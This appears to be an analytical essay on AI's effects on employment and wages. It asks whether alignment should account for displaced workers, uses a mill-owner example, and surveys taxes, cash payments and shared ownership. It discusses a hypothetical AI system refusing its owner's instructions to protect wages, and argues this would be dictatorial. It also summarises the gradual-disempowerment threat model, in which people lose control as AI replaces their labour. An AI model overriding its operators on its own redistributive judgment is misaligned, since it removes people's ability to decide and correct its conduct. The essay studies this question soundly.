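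The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that research can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still use it only modestly. The first redundancies that employers attributed to AI were mainly in finance and IT. These attributions aren't reliable evidence, because some firms may be using AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway.

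Firms that use AI heavily don't generally expect to shrink. In May, the Banque de France (2026) analysed a survey of euro-area firms and found that heavier AI users in manufacturing and services tended to expect faster employment growth. This might only mean that successful firms are quicker to buy new technology.

### What the data can't yet rule out

The American payroll data rule out widespread job losses up to June 2026, at least among the firms in the sample. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, according to Reuters, although he wanted the country to prepare for serious disruption.

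A slow effect on wages would be much harder to detect. Annual growth in American real pay went from 1.4% to −0.1% and back up to 0.7% within three quarters. If AI were lowering annual wage growth by half a percentage point, swings this large would hide the effect for several years. After ten years, though, wages would be about 5% lower than they would otherwise have been.

Most of the evidence also concerns earlier and weaker AI. The Danish records end in December 2024, when people mainly used chatbots to help with single tasks. AI agents that can finish a day's programming on their own are much newer, and even the ADP data cover only their first months. Firms also need time to reorganise work around them. Stable pay in 2024 is therefore poor evidence of how agents will affect pay in 2028.

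French employers expect larger effects. The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms on AI between February and April 2026, and Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions such as administration. Firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderate reduction in jobs over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, little of the gain will reach customers, and most will go to profits or to higher pay for the remaining workers.

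## What do definitions of alignment leave out?

Intent alignment leaves out everyone the operator doesn't care about, including workers whose pay falls. Wider definitions include those workers but don't specify how to weigh lost wages against cheaper goods.

To compare the definitions, take the earlier example of a home weaver who makes ten pieces of cloth a week for 10 pence each, and suppose there are a hundred like her. A mill owner buys an AI system to run his looms and tells it to make cloth as cheaply as possible. The system obeys, breaks no law and deceives nobody. It cuts the cost of weaving a piece to 4 pence, and the owner charges 5, which is low enough to keep rivals out. The weavers have to match his price, so each now earns 50 pence a week instead of 100.

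### Aligned with the mill owner

The system is aligned by Christiano's definition, because it is trying to do what the owner wants. It is also directly aligned in Korinek and Balwit's sense. Under both definitions, the weavers matter only as much as they matter to the owner. If he would hate to see them go hungry, a system that had learned this and predicted the fall in pay would fail him by not warning him. If he doesn't mind, the system is aligned even if it gives no warning.

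Korinek and Balwit make the same point with a developer called Mark, whose recommendation system keeps people on a social network longer but also makes politics more polarised. If the polarisation dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, but if he carries on regardless, the same software and the same harm are a failure of social alignment.

### A loss that works through prices

The weavers' loss is a pecuniary externality because it reaches them through the price of weaving. Korinek and Balwit use the same term for the fall in wages when AI displaces jobs without creating enough new ones.

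Economists usually worry less about such losses than about pollution. If smoke from the mill ruins washing worth 5,000 pence, nobody gains from the ruined washing. But when the price of weaving falls, the buyer saves whatever the weaver loses on each piece.

| | Change per week |
|---|---|
| Weavers | −5,000 pence |
| Buyers, on the 1,000 pieces the weavers still make | +5,000 pence |
| Buyers, on 400 extra pieces from the mill | +1,000 pence |
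| Mill owner's profit | +400 pence |
| Total | +1,400 pence |

The extra pieces go to people who would have paid between 5 and 10 pence for the weaving, so they gain 2.5 pence a piece on average. Taken together, people are 1,400 pence a week better off. The winners could repay the weavers in full and still be better off, so standard theory treats the weavers' loss as a transfer and the change as efficient.

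That conclusion assumes, among other things, that people can insure themselves against losses and borrow against future earnings. Workers often can't do either.

The first example is insurance. Suppose AI will soon arrive in many trades, and a worker who earns 100 pence faces even odds that it will halve her pay or raise it to 154. Her expected pay is 102 pence. With insurance, lucky and unlucky workers could pool the results and each get 102, but hardly anyone can buy insurance against their trade losing its value. If halving her income would hurt her as much as doubling it would help, the gamble is only as good for her as a certain wage of about 88 pence, so every worker in her position would rather the AI never came, even though it raises average pay.

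Limited borrowing causes a different kind of waste. Suppose a weaver earns 50 pence a week and could earn 90 as a mechanic after taking a course that costs 1,500 pence. The extra 40 pence a week would repay the cost in about nine months. But she can't save enough for the course from her current wage, and banks rarely lend to people without collateral. She remains a weaver, and the economy loses the more valuable work she could have done. The layoff trap is another exception, because the lost spending also lowers firms' own profits.

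Even when a change is efficient, nobody has to compensate the weavers. The mill owner couldn't compensate them alone even if he wanted to, because he gains 400 pence a week and they lose 5,000. Most of the gain goes to people who buy cloth, and only a tax or something like it could collect enough of that gain to compensate them.

Distribution can therefore matter even if nothing is wasted. Korinek and Balwit describe three rules that economists use to judge outcomes for a whole society. Suppose 2,000 buyers each have an income of 200 pence a week, so each gains about 3 pence. The last column shows the result if a tax on buyers and the mill funds a payment of 52 pence a week to each weaver. Everyone is still slightly better off than before the AI.

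| Rule | AI without compensation | AI with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's money | Better than no AI | Better |
| Add up everyone's well-being | Worse | Better |
| Look only at the worst-off | Worse | Better |

For the second rule, the table assumes that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of well-being. The weavers' losses then equal a hundred halvings of income, while the buyers' small savings add up to only about 43 doublings. Someone who gives extra weight to poor people's money can therefore oppose the uncompensated change without making an economic error.

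### Counting everyone the system affects

Social alignment takes the weavers into account, but it allows a system to cause some losses. Korinek and Balwit think an AI that creates a lot of value may well be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. They also discuss two large corporations whose AI systems compete for customers. Each system harms the other company, but both can be socially aligned because society accepts lawful competition that benefits consumers.

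The mill owner could defend his system in the same way. The comparison isn't perfect, because a shareholder can invest in many companies, while a weaver has only one trade.

People also disagree about what society should want. In the mill example, they would probably rank the three possible outcomes like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers | AI with compensation | No AI | AI without compensation |
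| Buyers and mill owner | AI without compensation | AI with compensation | No AI |

Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if its choices fit the rankings that society broadly agrees on. Everyone prefers AI with compensation to no AI, but they agree on no other ranking. The mill's system can't levy taxes to fund compensation. It can only run the looms or leave them idle, and people disagree about which is better, so social alignment doesn't determine what it should do.

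Voting doesn't always solve this problem. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method can turn individual rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for society, except by letting one person decide everything.

People agree more easily about extreme cases. Korinek and Balwit suspect that nearly everyone would object to building an AI that displaces all human labour without making sure that people have enough to live on. But thousands of systems that each do what the mill's system does could together produce that outcome, and each one might pass the test of social alignment even though the combined result fails it.

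Gabriel and Keeling, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), distinguish between the AI, its user, its developer and society, and call a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. At the mill, the owner is the user and the company that sold him the system is the developer. Society includes the weavers and the people who buy cloth.

A system can fail this test by giving the user too much, for instance by helping him dominate others or creating negative externalities. It can also fail by restricting him too much for the sake of a collective goal. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be loyal to their users, but not too loyal. They warn that developers may neglect people who don't use a system, especially when the harm is spread thinly. A fall in the going wage is this kind of harm, because it reaches weavers who have never dealt with the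 mill.

Their verdict on the mill depends on the word "disproportionately", whose meaning they would leave to principles that society chooses through fair deliberation. They also point out that we don't settle every conflict by weighing interests, because people have rights. This helps separate two kinds of harm to the weavers. Few countries give anyone a right to a particular piece rate, but many protect workers' privacy and their freedom to organise.

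Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that alignment means satisfying anyone's preferences, whether those of one user or of humanity as a whole. They would align each system with standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate and agree on. We expect a good mill manager to keep accurate books and maintain safe machines, but not usually to refuse better looms. If the weavers helped negotiate the standards, they might ask for notice before a new machine starts, or for a slower introduction. This approach gives the mill and the weavers a way to reach an answer, but we can't know in advance whether they would agree.

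### What AI companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for model behaviour, describes an AI assistant as basically a tool for users and developers. It has a small set of rules that users can't override, which cover things like catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company doesn't want its models to pursue its goal of benefiting humanity autonomously. If models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, the company would be deciding what is moral for a very large number of people. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business. A model that follows this example would be unlikely to refuse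 to help a mill cut its costs.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values so they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

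Those two values could cover the weavers if taken alone. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, with the same order of authority. It warns that a model that privately decides what future society should choose is replacing people's judgement with its own. A model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but the user decides, so the mill owner would probably get a warning at most.

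Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model Claude. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz notes that the version he reviewed doesn't address economic disruption or unemployment. He quotes the researcher David Manheim, who would like Claude to be mainly the user's assistant but also a trustee of broader human interests. When the two roles conflict, Manheim wants Claude to say so and suggest ways to resolve the conflict, instead of quietly favouring one side. At the mill, Claude might tell the owner that weavers' pay will probably halve, and that introducing the looms over ten years would let many older weavers retire first. Manheim accepts that such advice would make Claude somewhat less helpful to its users.

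### Should "alignment" cover wages?

Christiano preferred a narrow definition because a broader one would mix problems that need very different methods. In the mill example, machine learning researchers would work on getting the system to try to help its owner, while voters and governments would decide who should gain from cheaper cloth. Christiano also thought many of the excluded problems were less urgent.

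Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, replied that this obscures some urgent problems. If people hear that alignment matters most, and that it means only that a system tries to help, they may conclude that everything else can wait, including helping people work out their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by AI. Christiano partly agreed. He accepted that nobody should use a definition to rank research problems, and he withdrew urgency as an argument for his own definition. But he still wanted separate names for separate problems, partly because a very broad definition includes problems that would exist even without AI.

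Dai suggested including in the definition of alignment problems that AI makes much worse and problems that better AI design could help solve. Falling wages could meet the first condition but mostly fail the second, since better design wouldn't compensate the weavers.

Neither of them was discussing wages, which are an awkward case for both. Much of their argument was about whether to classify certain failures as problems of an AI's motivation or its competence. The mill's system tries to do what the owner wants and succeeds, so improving its motives or its skill would not help the weavers.

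In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue for a much wider definition of alignment. They think an economic system that doesn't serve human well-being and the environment is unlikely to produce AI that does, so they want to align the economy first. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and blames capitalism rather than AI.

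Their proposals come from post-growth economics, which opposes making growth in national income a goal for wealthy countries. They want society to treat AI as a commons, cap resource use and favour AI tools over autonomous agents. They would also replace optimising with "satisficing", stopping at a result that is good enough. If AI quickly replaces most labour, they think governments will need measures such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income.

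This account correctly attributes the pressure to cut weavers' pay to competition rather than to a flaw in the software. However, O'Neill and colleagues also claim that developing very capable AI in a growth-oriented economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth as a goal. That doesn't follow, because the mill system's goal is to weave cheap cloth for its owner, and it would have that goal whether or not the government cared about national income.

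The case for compensating workers doesn't depend on opposing growth. Faster investment and productivity growth probably helped end Britain's wage stagnation, and slower growth could leave less to share with displaced workers. There might be separate environmental reasons to slow growth.

A narrow definition of alignment, with a separate term for effects on society, seems more useful than one term for both. It lets researchers test whether a system follows its operator's wishes without first agreeing on what counts as a fair wage. Its main danger is that when a company truthfully calls its product aligned, the public may think the product is good for everyone.

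### Should one system protect wages?

Suppose the mill owner's system refused to run the looms in order to protect the weavers. If ten other mills have similar systems that do run them, the price of weaving still falls to 5 pence, the weavers still earn 50, and the owner loses his business.

This argument is weaker if most mills use the same AI model. A rule built into that model could keep up the price of weaving everywhere, at least until a competitor sold a model without the rule. But the developer would then be setting wages for an entire industry. In the example, it would preserve 5,000 pence a week for the weavers at a cost of 6,000 to cloth buyers. Governments often make choices like that, but unlike a developer, they can be voted out.

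A system would also often have trouble telling which action protects wages. In the translation example, the cheaper AI raised translators' pay and the more expensive one lowered it, and a single agency's system would have to guess how customers would respond to lower prices. A system that refused to automate in order to protect translators could easily make them poorer.

Even with perfect forecasts, an AI system would have to choose between rules like those in the earlier table, and people disagree about those rules for moral reasons. Korinek and Balwit point out that someone who acts on a mistaken view of what society wants is behaving like a dictator, however altruistic they are. The same is true of an AI system that overrides its owner to redistribute income.

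An obedient system favors whoever can pay for it, and mill owners can usually afford more AI than weavers can. This imbalance is a good reason to tax the gains or help weavers get access to AI. It's a weaker reason to let the mill's system decide what weavers should earn, because an owner who takes too much is at least subject to laws and taxes that others can change.

Korinek and Balwit's remedy also leaves the decision to governments. They suggest society could tax excessive automation and give the revenue to people who lose their jobs, but they oppose banning automation. They also want new norms on when AI developers should compensate workers.

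### Requests that a system should refuse

A system's own conduct matters more when its operator asks for something that society has already forbidden. Suppose two mills compete for loom operators and would each pay 80 pence a week. One owner asks his system to contact the other mill and agree on a wage of 60. An intent-aligned system would do it. But American antitrust law, for example, forbids competing employers from agreeing to fix wages, so a system could refuse without a theory of fair pay.

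Wage-fixing also differs from the cheaper loom in its effects. Some people who would have worked for 70 pence stay away at 60, although their work is worth 80 to the mill. Cloth worth making never gets made, so the deal is inefficient even by the standards of ordinary economic theory. Refusal is also more effective against wage-fixing, because an agreement to hold down pay needs several employers, and if one stays out, workers can go there for better wages. A single system that refuses can therefore help workers at both mills.

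In a less clear case, two mills might buy the same pay-setting software, which recommends wages based on confidential data from both. Pay could end up lower than under real competition even though nobody proposed an agreement. It would be hard for the software to follow a rule against wage-fixing unless its developer had considered such cases in advance.

Or suppose the owner asks his AI system to secretly read workers' messages and list the likely organisers of a union. In the nineteenth century he would have needed informers, who cost money and might refuse or tell the workers. An obedient AI could watch everyone for almost nothing. Korinek and Balwit make a similar point about government surveillance, which needed fewer legal limits when it took a lot of labour. They think society should now impose some rules directly on AI systems, because this limits what an unethical company can do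 with them. It can also make violations easier to detect, since regulators can test a lending algorithm for bias more easily than they can examine the private judgements of many loan officers.

OpenAI's published rules give its models some grounds to refuse both requests. The 2025 Model Spec prohibits models from helping with persecution or mass surveillance and from breaking the law. Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps the company's red lines and puts more emphasis on obeying applicable laws and not exposing private information. It's uncertain whether secretly watching one mill's workers would count as mass surveillance. The rules on privacy and the law fit the case better, since US labour law, for example, generally forbids employers from spying on union activity.

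However, a rule to obey the law protects workers only as well as the law does. Under the Combination Acts, which in practice restrained workers but not employers, a law-abiding AI would have refused to help weavers organise and might have helped a mill owner prosecute them. Gabriel and Keeling ask for AI to respect rights, which would give it a reason to refuse the owner even when the law was on his side. But someone has to decide which rights count, and weavers would probably have had little say in 1800, when very few of them could vote.

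## Could workers regain ground the way they did in the nineteenth century?

Workers could regain ground in a similar way as long as employers still need them. New tasks, stronger unions and cheap imported food may have helped British workers, but these mostly help people who earn wages. If AI made human work almost worthless, people without wealth would have to live on taxes on AI profits or on a share of the capital that earns them. Whether they got either would depend on how much political influence they kept.

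### New tasks that people can keep

Railways created jobs, such as driving locomotives, that machines did not take over for generations. New tasks today will help workers only if AI takes long enough to learn them. Suppose a worker pays £12,000 for a course that leads to a job paying £6,000 a year more than her old one. She recovers the cost after two years, but if AI can do the new job after one year, she is left £6,000 worse off. Better AI could take over some of the tasks that Danish chatbot users had taken on, such as checking AI output.

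Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker AI*, want governments to encourage AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They think companies invest too little in such tools because of poor incentives, the influence of past choices and a widespread belief in automation for its own sake. The nine policy directions they consider include investments in health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement, and intellectual property rights for workers' expertise.

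The American payroll tax shows how taxes can favour automation. Employers pay 7.65% on most wages, so a worker on $50,000 costs her employer $53,825. If software can do her job for $52,000, the employer saves money by replacing her, although she was cheaper before tax. Cutting the tax would remove this distortion. But payroll taxes, including the part workers pay, supply about a third of federal revenue, and the government would have to find that money elsewhere.

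*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the free-market think tank AEI, reports that the economist Joshua Gans sees a basic contradiction in the plan to steer AI. The post argues that technology's effects on jobs are too messy for policymakers to direct. The translation example supports this objection, since the same kind of automation raised or lowered pay depending on its price. Steering could also backfire if more automation would still raise average wages, as *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates for all twelve industrialised economies it examined.

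That result doesn't apply if labour's share is falling because companies have more market power, which lowers wages directly. The case for antitrust enforcement is therefore stronger than the case for having officials pick technologies. Steering is more practical in schools and hospitals, where governments often choose the equipment.

### What unions can still win

MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (May 2026) concludes that new technology raises wages only when workers also have enough power. That condition is too strict for nineteenth-century Britain, where wages began to rise well before most workers had the vote. But employers then needed more and more workers.

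A union's power depends on what it would cost to replace its members. Suppose an hour of a clerk's work brings in £30 and the clerk earns £18. If no machine can do the job, a union could push pay towards £30. If AI can do it for £20, the firm will replace its clerks rather than pay them more than that. If AI can do it for £5, the union can't protect even the current wage unless it can stop the firm from using AI.

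Unions can gain more by bargaining before the technology can replace their members. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI, while the studios still couldn't do without them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier victims of automation did. Handloom weavers lacked this advantage because anyone could learn their trade quickly.

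### How far cheaper essentials could help

American grain let British workers buy more with their wages after 1870. AI could have a similar effect by making services such as legal advice or tutoring cheaper, but it can't easily produce more land in cities. If rent takes a third of a household's budget and doesn't fall, the cost of living can't fall by more than two-thirds, even if everything else becomes free. A worker whose pay drops by 80% would then be poorer whatever happened to other prices.

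Governments can lower rents more directly by letting people build more homes. This would help workers even if AI never affected their pay, so it is good policy under almost any forecast. However, cheap goods are of little use to someone with no income.

### Does political influence depend on being needed?

Acemoglu and Robinson think the British elite extended the vote to avoid a revolution. People can threaten one more easily when the country needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

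*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Once AI does most work better, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to rivals that don't. Companies that replace people will grow richer and can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. A government that lives off taxes on AI will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

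Every AI system could do what its operator wanted throughout this process, as the mill owner's system did. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning individual systems isn't enough. One of them, David Duvenaud, called liberal democracy a historical aberration in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks it arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with other states.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine, makes a related argument by comparing AI to oil. Some governments with large oil revenues neglect their people because they don't depend on their taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive. Rich democracies still depend heavily on taxing their people. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

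Oil states have a mixed record. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That doesn't fit Oman, where deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person as Oman, slightly over $8,000 a year, but infant mortality there was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think rulers in such countries spend on welfare when they fear losing power. If so, people can matter to a government that doesn't need their work, but perhaps only while they can threaten it.

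Norway has also avoided the curse, by investing its oil money in a fund that benefits most of its citizens. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse*, which contrasts Norway with Congo, fairly objects that the two countries differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions explain the result. The comparison shows that neglect isn't inevitable, but not how another country could avoid it.

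### Pensioners, protest and AI advocates

Pensioners are an everyday example of people who have political influence without working. In Britain, the prospect of paying for social care out of property wealth helped deprive Theresa May of her majority in the 2017 election, according to an article in The Political Quarterly. Another article in the same journal argues that governments with many older voters invest too little in education and skills because those voters care more about pensions and low inflation.

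Pensioners have political influence without having jobs. But they live in countries that still depend on other people's work, and the workers who pay for pensions expect to receive one themselves someday. Owners of AI companies wouldn't have that reason to support people without jobs. So we can't infer much from pensioners' influence about whether elections would stay fair if a government needed hardly any workers.

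*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blog post, argues that people would still own the capital even if they earned no wages, and could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. According to the post, a small group of people holding extreme power is much more likely than everyone losing it. This is little comfort to workers, most of whom would be outside that group. Investment income is also riskier to depend on than a wage. Someone who loses her savings can rebuild them if she can work, but otherwise she depends entirely on the state to protect what she owns.

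The post also suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. It might read draft laws, warn people when a change would cut their income, and help them find others who object. Intent alignment would help here, because the citizen would be the operator. But companies and governments would also have AI systems, probably better ones, and a government that feared protest could restrict what citizens' systems could do.

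Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out public resistance that could slow it down. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI provoke a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops. That reaction could come before AI replaces most workers, while strikes still hurt employers.

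His main point is convincing, since people rarely accept large losses quietly. But resistance doesn't always succeed. He concedes that the machine-breaking of 1811–12 and the riots against threshing machines in the 1830s often had short-lived direct effects. He also notes that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power.

Angry voters may not choose redistribution either. Research reviewed in *What is Work For?* (2026) suggests that people who lose income to trade or automation tend to move towards anti-establishment populist parties. *What is Work For?* also surveyed 5,688 workers and grouped them by what they value in work. Those with a "transactional" view of their jobs were the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's politics, at 0.19 standard deviations above average. The difference is small, and it measures expectations rather than votes.

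Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more confident that ordinary politics will work. They propose companies that AI systems run and people own, and answer worries about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, regulate these companies and tax their assets. This assumes that votes will keep their force, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very serious outcome. That seems reasonable, because nobody has seen a country whose economy didn't need its people.

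### What to tax when wages shrink

Governments now raise much of their money by taxing wages, so a fall in labour income would cut their revenue just as more people needed help. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) think taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue while people still consume most of what the economy produces.

A consumption tax can redistribute income if the government pays the revenue out in equal amounts. Suppose an owner spends £200,000 a year, a former worker spends £20,000, and the tax is 20% of spending. The tax raises £44,000, and each person receives £22,000. The former worker gains £18,000 after tax, and the owner loses the same amount. Without the payments, the tax would make the former worker poorer.

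The tax would raise less if AI systems used most output to build more computers and power stations. A 20% consumption tax raises 16% of national income when people consume 80% of it, but only 4% when they consume 20%. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood consider taxing the AI systems themselves, which they compare to harvesting. If £100 of AI capital grows to £110 in a year, taking the £100 now means giving up £110 next year. A society should wait if it cares almost as much about next year as about this one, and collect the tax now if it is less patient. People who need food can't wait long, so the tax that maximises revenue over a century may be too low at the start.

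The effects of a tax on AI also depend on which AI is taxed. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish services that people consume from capital that firms use in production. A tax on an AI game mostly affects the people who play it. A tax on AI that a drug company uses for research also discourages the research, so there may be less income to share later. According to a summary of their framework, they would spare the normal return on capital but heavily tax income from things like land, radio spectrum and unique datasets, whose supply is fixed and so wouldn't shrink in response to a tax.

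*Position* favours a token tax, which would charge for the small units of text that AI systems process. It recommends that governments pass one early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax was still a proposal in March 2026. Token use would be fairly easy to measure when companies sell AI by the token, but the tax would charge a tool that helps a translator at the same rate as one that replaces her. The automation tax in the layoff-trap model targets replacement directly, but tax inspectors would have to decide which jobs a firm had automated. South Korea came closest to such a tax in 2018, when it reduced a tax break for investment in automation.

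Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects that the case for taxing computing power relies on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. Given how little AI had affected average pay by 2026, that is a good argument against a high tax now, but a weaker one against deciding in advance what to tax if labour income collapses.

### Cash payments and shared ownership

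Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of national income. The government would recover some of that through higher taxes on people who don't need the money.

The nonprofit OpenResearch tested payments of this size in an American trial, giving 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week and labour force participation by 2 percentage points, according to results published in 2024. The trial suggests that most people don't stop working when they receive such payments. It can't show what would happen if millions of people had no other income, or whether voters would keep funding the payments.

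Shared ownership would give people income directly from capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that when income shifts from labour to capital, inequality rises unless ownership spreads, because each person has only one brain to work with, while a few people can own most of the capital.

A few governments already run schemes of this kind:

| Scheme | What it does | Size |
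|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend, since 1982 | Pays residents from a fund built on oil revenue | Usually $1,000–2,000 a year |
| Norway's oil fund | Invests oil revenue and helps pay for public services | Over $300,000 per person |
| American children's accounts, under a 2025 law | Invest $1,000 in shares for each child born from 2025 to 2028 | About $3,400 at age 18, if shares return 7% a year |

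None of these funds began as a response to AI, and only Norway's is large enough to replace much of a wage. If it pays out 3% a year, it provides about $9,000 per person. A United States fund of the same size per person would need roughly $100 trillion, more than the American stock market is worth. Politicians can also cut the payouts, as Alaska's governor did in 2016 when he reduced the dividend by about half during a budget crisis.

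### What still works when wages are near zero

Suppose a country has a national income of £100 billion. Workers own no capital and receive £60 billion of it in wages. In one future, AI raises national income to £120 billion and workers still receive £60 billion. In the other, national income doubles to £200 billion but total wages fall to £10 billion. The table shows how much workers would gain from each remedy, assuming the remedy doesn't change how much the country produces.

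| Remedy | Gain when wages are £60 billion | Gain when wages are £10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Unions raise pay by 10% | £6 billion | £1 billion |
| Government tops up wages by 20% | £12 billion | £2 billion |
| Everything workers buy costs 20% less | £15 billion | £2.5 billion |
| Cash payments from a 25% tax on capital income | £15 billion | £47.5 billion |
| Workers own a quarter of all capital | £15 billion | £47.5 billion |

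Higher pay, wage top-ups and lower prices all lose most of their value when wages collapse. So do existing policies such as the American earned income tax credit, which adds to the pay of low earners. The table leaves out new tasks because they would help by preventing the collapse. New tasks wouldn't prevent it if AI could learn every one as quickly as people could.

Capital taxes and shared ownership help workers more as a larger share of income goes to capital. In the second future, either one would bring workers' income to £57.5 billion, almost what they had before. The tax could raise less than the table shows if owners moved their capital abroad or invested less. But it could start quickly, whereas shared ownership would require the country to buy a quarter of its capital or take it from the present owners.

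If a country's capital is worth five times its national income, buying a quarter of it would cost 125% of a year's income. To save that much over 20 years, the government would have to set aside about 3.8% of national income every year, assuming it earned 5% a year, reinvested all the returns, and the economy didn't grow. Waiting until wages had fallen would make this harder, because most people would have less to contribute and the shares would probably cost more.
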